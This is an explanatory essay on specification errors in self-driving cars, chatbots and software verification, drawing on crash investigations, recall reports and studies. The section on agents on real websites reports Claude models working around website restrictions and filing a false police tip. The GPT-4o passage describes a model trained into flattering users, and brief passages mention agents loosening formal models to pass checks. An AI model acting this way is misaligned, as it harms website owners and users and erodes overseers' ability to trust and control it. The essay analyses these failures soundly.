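On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
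|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

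The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving with the traffic. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was.

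The car was still 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet within the software's own braking limits. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to stop, and two other design decisions made things worse. First, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alarm sounded to alert her. Second, once the delay ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and it had slowed to that speed only because it was approaching a right turn.

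The system reported no failures during the trip. As far as the evidence goes, the braking logic and the handling of earlier positions worked as Uber had designed them, so their flaws were specification errors. The design relied on the domain assumptions that labels would stay fairly stable and that the operator would be watching the road. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. The unstable labels are harder to classify, because they could reflect the perception software's training data as well as its design.

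Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, but an uneventful trip with an operator aboard shows only that the software and the operator together avoided a crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

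After the crash, Uber repaired the software by changing its intended behavior in two ways. The software would now keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it would brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

### Cars that moved when they should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

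Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise had commissioned. The collision-detection software wrongly identified a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact, which is a sensible response. But the design relied on the assumption that nobody would be under the car, and the car had no reliable way to check. The woman's legs were in a camera's view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify them. The car stopped early because a wheel was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

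Some of the problems arose before the first impact. While the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up by 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her. She did leave the lane, but when she came back, the car was going faster and had less time to react. The software also calculated paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but it had no step that took such a collision into account. Even so, the Cruise car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she re-entered its lane.

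The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman takes this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", a term from a road-vehicle safety standard for designs that work as built but aren't good enough for the situations they meet. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and one called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a 95% chance of meeting one in random driving, testers would need to drive about 30 million to 300 million miles. A safety analyst could have identified the same situation with much less effort by asking what happens if the car pulls over with someone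 underneath it.

The defect that Cruise declared in its recall is close to a textbook specification error. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise said the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response".

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, had a less harmful failure of the same general kind in 2025. Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law requires, but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explains the cause in its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until a release dated 20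 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of its way.

The mistake was in an old rule, but it had no effect until a different part of the software was improved. Testing the old rule with the old predictions would not have revealed it. The faulty prediction may have come from a learned model, but Waymo's remedy was to rank staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of the way. The defect affected all 3,067 vehicles with the relevant software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

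Waymo validated the new software and finished installing it on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car then asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped correctly before it consulted the assistant, so correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented this incident. The design mistake was to let the assistant's answer override the car's decision to stop.

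In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. That alone doesn't show whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year had passed since. If ten incidents had happened in those two months and twenty in the following year, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA is treating the total as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

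### When standing still is the danger

The opposite mistake is to treat stopping as always safe. In October 2019, the Starship delivery robot in Hollander's example of a specification error was waiting on the ramp between a street and the sidewalk in Pittsburgh. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, needed that ramp to get out of the road before the traffic started. She described the encounter in *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), and the University of Pittsburgh paused its trial of the robots.

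Most pedestrians could step around the robot, but it became dangerous because of a fact about wheelchairs and kerbs. A developer could have foreseen the danger by asking a wheelchair user.

Hollander suggested in October 2025 that a team that had learned from this robot might also think of a driverless car that stays put as a tsunami approaches. A milder version happened in San Francisco less than three months later, when a power cut on a Saturday in December blacked out nearly a third of the city, including many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

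Here the developers had anticipated the situation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the arrangement had worked in smaller power cuts. The false assumption was that a few assistants could serve many cars. They can if the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. The database whose two copies fill up at once has the same weakness. Repeatedly testing one car at one dark junction wouldn't have revealed it.

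In Fortune (2025), Koopman notes that self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop when unsure. That default is reasonable for one car on a quiet street but poor for hundreds of cars in a city where fire engines need to get through. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. This reduces the risk of blocking traffic but slightly increases another risk, since a car that asks for help less often will sometimes go when an assistant would have told it to wait.

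Developers have to weigh stopping too little against stopping too much for each kind of hazard. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop for a lane that was too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In November several of its cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The November problem looks more like too much stopping, although the two problems may have unrelated causes.

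Waymo's cars also had repeated trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, says that the cars might drive into these zones at speed, either because the software failed to recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which the software also put two sensible aims in the wrong order. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways four months later. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

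### The driving record as a whole

A list of failures like this makes driverless cars look worse than they probably are. Waymo says its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). This is the company's own comparison, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it uses. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, which is plenty for comparing injuries but well short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for comparing deaths.

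Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. In the January incident in Austin, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus while its stop arms were out were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That could well be true even if some violations continued.

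A good average safety record can hide a serious design mistake around school buses, because most driving doesn't involve them. Human errors are also spread over millions of different drivers, whereas every Waymo car running the software with the wrong priorities would make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

Some failures also barely appear in crash statistics. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the harm happens to a patient elsewhere, and nobody records it as a crash. Safety statistics can easily omit the same requirements as the specification.

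### A flattering model and three infrastructure bugs

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with nearly everything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, including by validating their doubts or encouraging their anger.

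The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, in which the model answers a fixed set of test questions, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the evaluation results and user data looked good.

OpenAI traces the change to the training objective, to which it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful, but people tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

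The user trial was a poor test for this mistake because it measured whether people liked the answers, which was also what the new training rewarded. If approval is a bad guide to quality, the trial and the training will be wrong in the same direction, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident. OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models, but it had no check for it.

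Four months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. This time the fault really was in the implementation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text that a model can take into account). It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first. After an unrelated change to the way Anthropic balanced the load between servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
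- A misconfigured group of servers sometimes gave high probability to words that had no business in the answer, so that a reply in English might suddenly include Thai characters.
- A change to the code that picks the next word exposed a bug in a compiler. An operation that should have found the most probable words quickly sometimes returned completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround for a different problem had been hiding this, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

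The two episodes looked much the same to users. A familiar model had got worse, people shared examples online, and the company's evaluations had not clearly revealed the problem. Anthropic says its tests didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The complaints were also inconsistent, because each bug affected different servers at different rates. If anything, Anthropic's implementation bugs were more puzzling to outsiders than OpenAI's badly chosen objective, which produced one recognisable symptom.

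Engineers with access to the system can tell an implementation bug from a design mistake. A model's weights and the text so far determine how probable each next word should be. If the servers' output doesn't match those probabilities, the implementation is wrong, and running the same weights on a server known to work will give normal answers again. GPT-4o would have kept flattering users on such a server, because its own servers were correctly running a model that had learned to flatter. Donaldson's Keystone project could help with implementation bugs like Anthropic's but not with design mistakes like OpenAI's.

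The repairs differed accordingly. Anthropic corrected its routing and its code and left the models alone. OpenAI put back an earlier model.

### Agents on real websites

AI agents carry out tasks by using software and websites, so they can cause problems outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, a model encountered a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

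In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police were more concerned that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

An ordinary implementation bug would not explain a pattern like this. Developers want agents to be persistent, and training that rewards finished tasks will tend to encourage persistence. Trying another route is useful when a web page fails to load but not when a website refuses permission, and a model rewarded mostly for finishing tasks may respond to both in the same way. This explanation fits the reported behaviour, but it is an inference, and unclear instructions or a badly designed task could produce the same result.

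Anthropic's evaluations also relied on a false domain assumption, that a model's actions during a test would have no effect outside it. Afterwards, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic, because agents in real use have access to live websites.

### Who counts, and what they count

Counts in the school bus case differ. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the defect, while Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's own summary lists eight citations from the Austin district. These figures may all be accurate, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and Waymo counted only the citations it attributed to this defect.

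Comparing different kinds of system is even harder. Cruise reported its risk per mile, while Anthropic reported the share of requests affected by its routing error. A count of unintended web actions would mean little without the number of agent runs. Nobody can convert these measures into a common rate of design mistakes. A company that monitors its systems closely will also report more failures than one that doesn't.

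Companies also choose much of what outsiders learn. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was briefing regulators and journalists. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left it out, and the video it showed journalists ended at the first impact. Koopman advises readers to assume that even the later reports, which Cruise commissioned, give the most favourable picture possible. After the San Francisco power cut, a commentary from Stanford's internet law centre, CIS, argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its incidents. Police, fire crews and school bus cameras provide some independent evidence about cars. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders have no equivalent evidence and depend on users' complaints and what the developer decides to publish.

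Even a developer that wants to be open about a failure may not know its cause. Uber's engineers could identify the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Waymo's engineers could identify the order of two priorities, because people had designed both. OpenAI could say only that several changes had probably combined to make its model more sycophantic. It could have tested this by retraining the model with each change left out in turn, but four changes can combine in 16 ways, and each training run of a large model is expensive. Restoring the old version stopped the flattery but did not show which change had caused it.

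## How well methods for finding missing requirements work

Most of the missing requirements behind these failures fit in one sentence, such as "don't pull over if someone may be under the car", but it is hard to think of that sentence before the accident. Engineers have several methods for finding missing requirements. How well these methods work is difficult to measure because nobody knows how many requirements a system still lacks, so researchers usually compare one method with another or count how many known mistakes a method finds.

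### Several programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, usually so that the system can outvote a faulty version. Disagreements between the versions can also reveal where the teams read the specification differently. Both uses depend on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification came from an earlier experiment at another institute, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove ambiguities. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A 28th program, which had already passed several million tests,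 supplied the correct answers.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and on some of those, eight failed at once. If failures at the average rate were independent, more than one program would fail on at most about 170 of the tests, and eight would fail together no more than about once in eight billion billion tests.

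Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately still stumble over the same hard parts of a problem. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this idea into a formula in 1985. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For two versions picked at random,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If versions failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and that a tenth of programmers fail on each of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 on average. Under independence, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the formula gives one in 10,000.

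A missing requirement is the extreme case. Every team follows the same specification, so θ is close to 1 in any situation it omits. The versions agree on the wrong answer, and neither voting nor comparing them reveals the mistake. Knight and Leveson mention one project that tried to avoid this by writing two specifications independently and comparing them mathematically, which did find specification faults. But two people who interview the same customers may well leave out the same requirement.

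The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programmers were students following no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that versions can fail together without identical faults, and that they often failed on the same input because of faults in quite different parts of the code. The critics had run their versions on only 1,000 inputs and, as far as their papers show, had never tested for independence. At a failure rate of 0.0007, a version would fail less than once on average in that many inputs. A NASA study of 20 versions, whose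 team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson are more convincing here, although they claimed only that the versions did not fail independently on the one problem they tested. Voting still helped. According to the same reply, groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than single versions. If failures had been independent, the expected improvement would have been at least 470 times.

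AI has removed one practical objection to N-version programming, the cost of writing a program many times. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 AI models and found that agents can produce enough versions cheaply. It is less clear how much variety they add. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that most studies of AI-written code measure whether it is correct or how much it varies, neither of which shows whether versions fail together. Models from different companies do make the same mistakes, as 15 of 18 did on one easy question about spatial relationships.

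A second model is probably worth using as a reviewer. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in one developer's logs, a different model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. Claude might have caught some of those bugs on a second look, and the logs can't separate the effect of switching models from the effect of reviewing again.

### Hazard analysis

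Hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm instead of examining its program. In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could break and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Both methods suit accidents caused by broken parts, but no part of the spoiler logic broke at Warsaw.

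Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of that kind. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
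4. Work out how each of these could happen, including through a controller's false picture of the world, and write requirements to prevent it.

Here is how the third step might look for the command that went wrong in the Cruise crash, "pull over after a collision":

| Question | Hazardous case |
|---|---|
| What if the car doesn't pull over? | It blocks a lane on a fast road |
| What if it does? | Someone is under the car |
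| What if it does so at the wrong time? | It moves before it has checked its surroundings |
| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | It ends up across two lanes, or hits something at the kerb |

Although the second row is easy to fill in now, the method would have led Cruise's engineers to consider the question before the crash. They wouldn't have needed to imagine a woman thrown from another car's path.

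There is encouraging but limited evidence that STPA finds more than older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to one collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

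The Electric Power Research Institute ran a more telling comparison, in which experts applied several methods to a nuclear plant design. According to Leveson, only STPA found the scenario of a real accident at such a plant, an accident the analysts didn't know about. This is close to the ideal test because it checks a method against a mistake that its users had not listed. However, the test covered only one accident, and Leveson invented STPA.

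A team using STPA can't examine a command or a person missing from its diagram. The team would catch the delivery robot's mistake only if the diagram included pedestrians who can't step off the kerb. STPA also doesn't provide the facts needed to check an assumption. Boeing had already listed the hazard of MCAS activating wrongly, but only a more realistic simulator test could have corrected its assumption about pilots.

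### Scenarios mixed at random

Coverage-driven verification, which came from chip design, uses a computer to generate situations that nobody thought of individually. Engineers list the dimensions that might matter, such as weather, road layout and what other drivers do. A program picks random values for each, runs the simulation and applies automatic checks. It also records which combinations it has tried, so that engineers can direct later runs towards untried ones. Hollander, whose company sells such tools for driverless cars, is one of the method's main advocates.

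Random testing needs far fewer runs to find a failure that depends on only a few dimensions. Ten dimensions with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations, far too many to write by hand. But if a failure needs particular values of just three dimensions, one random run in 125 will contain them on average, and about 375 runs give a 95% chance of triggering it, even if the testers don't know which three matter. If the failure needs particular values of all ten, the same chance takes about 29 million runs.

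Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failures in several kinds of conventional software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). Most failures depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. This supports testing by randomly mixing conditions, at least for failures that people had noticed. The method may work less well on learned systems. KataGo's weakness depended on the shape of a whole ring of stones, and millions of games of self-play had not corrected it.

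Randomly mixing scenario elements produces new combinations, but only of elements that someone listed. Waymo's school bus defect would probably have been easy to find in a simulator that included stopped school buses and checked whether the car passed them. The Cruise dragging would have been much harder to find, because the simulated pedestrian would have to end up underneath the car, and many simulators end the run at a collision.

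The car industry has a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that occur when a vehicle has no fault, including those caused by an insufficient specification. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers are supposed to make the known hazardous scenarios safe, search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and driving, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

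They can't count unknown scenarios, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / total observations

If 10,000 hours of driving include 40 kinds of hazard that occurred exactly once, the chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is about 0.4%. A manufacturer with that result should keep looking for new hazards. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble past ones and that someone recognises a hazard when it appears. If a car delays an ambulance and nobody notices, that hazard is not counted.

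### AI as the searcher

Code often contains hints about what its programmers intended, in names, comments and the way its parts fit together. Anthropic built an agent that uses these hints to infer properties the code should have, then writes tests for them. How well AI can find missing requirements depends on how well it can infer rules that nobody has written down.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) comes close to measuring how well a method finds missing requirements. The researchers define a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with an implicit rule about how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause a crash, so ordinary automatic tools have nothing to detect. The researchers took 21 logic bugs that people had already found and fixed in the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. They gave the model Claude Mythos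 5 the unfixed code and, in some trials, the violated rule. They counted a bug as found when the model supplied an input on which the fixed and unfixed programs behaved differently.

They compared four methods. In code review, an agent reads the program and tries out its suspicions. In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for a step that fails. The other two were fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out what conditions lead to each part of the program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

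| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The model found almost all the bugs when it was given the rule, but code review without the rule missed about half. For these bugs, most of the difficulty was therefore in working out the requirement rather than reading the code. Models are quickly getting better at finding such bugs without the rule. In those trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug by code review, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The researchers also found unreported bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of Linux that checks small programs before they run.

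All 21 bugs broke rules that people eventually recognised, so none involved a requirement that still hasn't occurred to anyone. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and the scores don't measure how many false alarms a developer would have to read. False alarms may be a serious problem. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found that models told to fix bugs repeatedly reported them in correct programs, and damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones.

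Fuzzing did badly here because it needs a failure that a computer can recognise. It does much better on security holes that corrupt memory. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer with an AI system on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. The overlap was 25% by direct comparison and about 60% in separate experiments, so each tool found many that the other missed.

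Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, went further and had AI agents write formal specifications for 48 existing systems. Most were distributed databases and similar programs, in which messages can arrive in any order and machines can fail. The agents work through these steps:

1. They read the code, documents, past changes and users' complaints, and write down rules that should always hold, citing evidence for each.
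2. They write a formal model of the program in a language called TLA+.
3. They run the real program and check that the model allows everything it did. If it doesn't, they repair the model.
4. A model checker explores the states the model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule.
5. The agents try to reproduce the violation in the real program.

Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The team reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One of the new bugs, a deadlock in a library that comes with the GCC compiler, dated from 2021. Another, in HashiCorp's Raft library, seems to come from a false domain assumption. Servers treat regular "heartbeat" messages as a sign that their leader is working, but a leader whose disk has stalled can still send them. The other servers then don't elect a replacement, so the whole group stops accepting data.

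In step 3, agents tend to make the model match the record by loosening it until it allows almost anything. Specula catches this by checking the repaired model against the rules again. *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), from Antithesis, a firm that sells testing tools, also examines whether an AI-written model corresponds to the software.

The rules themselves are harder to check, because an AI that infers a specification from code can turn a mistake in the code into a rule. Systems that follow the Raft protocol normally report data as committed only after most of the servers have saved it to permanent storage. Specula found that MongoDB can be set to report data as committed when most servers hold it only in memory, which is faster but risks losing data in a power cut, so it wrote a weaker rule for MongoDB. This rule was correct because MongoDB's developers had deliberately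 accepted that risk for speed. But if a programmer had made the same change by mistake and described it confidently, the evidence would have looked much the same, and the model checker would have confirmed that the program followed the mistaken rule.

A published protocol gives some protection because people wrote it independently of the program, but most software has no such document. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that a run in which AI writes everything can find bugs very effectively but doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

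AI's ability to notice an omission seems to depend heavily on having something to compare against. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* removed one check from a program that had supposedly only been reorganised, then asked agents to verify the work. Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the old code had simply moved to new files, so that the two versions lined up, but in only 8 of 74 where the code had been through a 2,782-line rewrite. This is a small study of one company's code, but the Mars Polar Lander's engineers lost a requirement in much the same way, while turning one document into another. If a requirement was never written down, there is even less to compare against.

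### Contradictions in the rules for chatbots

AI companies now publish specifications of how their language models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched these specifications for faults. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as making a business profitable and treating people fairly. They then measured how differently twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded.

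The reasoning is that a clear specification should lead models trained on it to similar answers, so disagreement suggests a contradiction or a gap. The models disagreed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Among OpenAI's models, requests with high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent violations of OpenAI's own specification. Some problems were direct contradictions. For example, an instruction to assume that users mean well can conflict with a restriction on dangerous information. In other cases, the text allowed several answers of very different quality. AI judges also often disagreed about whether answers complied, which may reflect vague wording as much as bad judging.

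This is N-version programming applied to a specification, and it has the same weakness. If every model handles a situation badly in the same way, there is no disagreement to measure. Before April 2025, a test like this might well have found that all of a company's models flattered users a little, and so shown no disagreement.

Developers can respond by adding rules, but each new rule can conflict with the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently relied more on explaining their reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced a list of separate principles with an account of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values, within firm boundaries. OpenAI argues that more capable models need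 judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The Mars lander shows why it can help to know the reason for a requirement. An engineer who knew that the ban on using the touchdown sensors at high altitude was meant to guard against false signals would have been less likely to drop it, and could have recognised that the unfolding of the legs was the kind of event the ban was meant for. The purpose of a rule may also apply to cases its author did not foresee.

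Another argument for giving a model reasons for its rules is that it may learn more from a rule than its author intended. Anthropic's example is that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Experiments on emergent misalignment make this kind of generalization plausible, although they used harmful training data, not merely rigid rules.

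The case for rules is that people can predict and check them. A tester can write an automatic check for "never drive past a school bus with flashing lights", but not for "use good judgement near school buses". Rules are also harder to argue away when users try to talk a model into something. In Austin, the Waymo car followed its rule and stopped, then went wrong when it deferred to a human's judgement. A model's judgement is itself a learned rule, and training may not convey even a well-written explanation.

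It seems sensible to use firm rules where the danger is grave and easy to recognise, and to give the model reasons elsewhere, as both companies roughly do. But people can only write such rules for dangers they have already identified, so the model has to rely on its judgement alone for grave dangers that nobody foresaw.

### Limiting the damage of what is missed

Since every search misses some requirements, engineers also try to contain failures they haven't predicted. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a widely used design in which a complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a much simpler, well-understood controller when it detects danger, early enough for the simpler controller to recover. The monitor works without identifying why the complex controller is failing, so it can catch undiagnosed mistakes in a learned model.

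For a car approaching an obstacle, the monitor has to brake when the distance left falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of braking. At 15 metres per second (34 mph), with a half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², this is about 26 metres. If a wet road halves the braking, it is 45 metres, and a monitor designed for dry roads would act almost 19 metres too late. It would also fail if its sensors missed the obstacle.

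Even this simple monitor therefore works only if someone has named the danger (hitting an obstacle) and is right about the sensors and the road. It can then be very effective, as Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest. The fallback must also be safe, and stopping was not safe for the delivery robot or for the Waymo cars that blocked streets during a power cut.

Staged release requires fewer assumptions about what will go wrong. A developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and extends or withdraws it. But this only catches failures common enough to appear in the small group. In the earlier example, a flaw affects one case in a million in a service that handles ten million a day. If 1% of users have the new version for a week, it handles 700,000 cases, and there is about an even chance that the flaw never appears.

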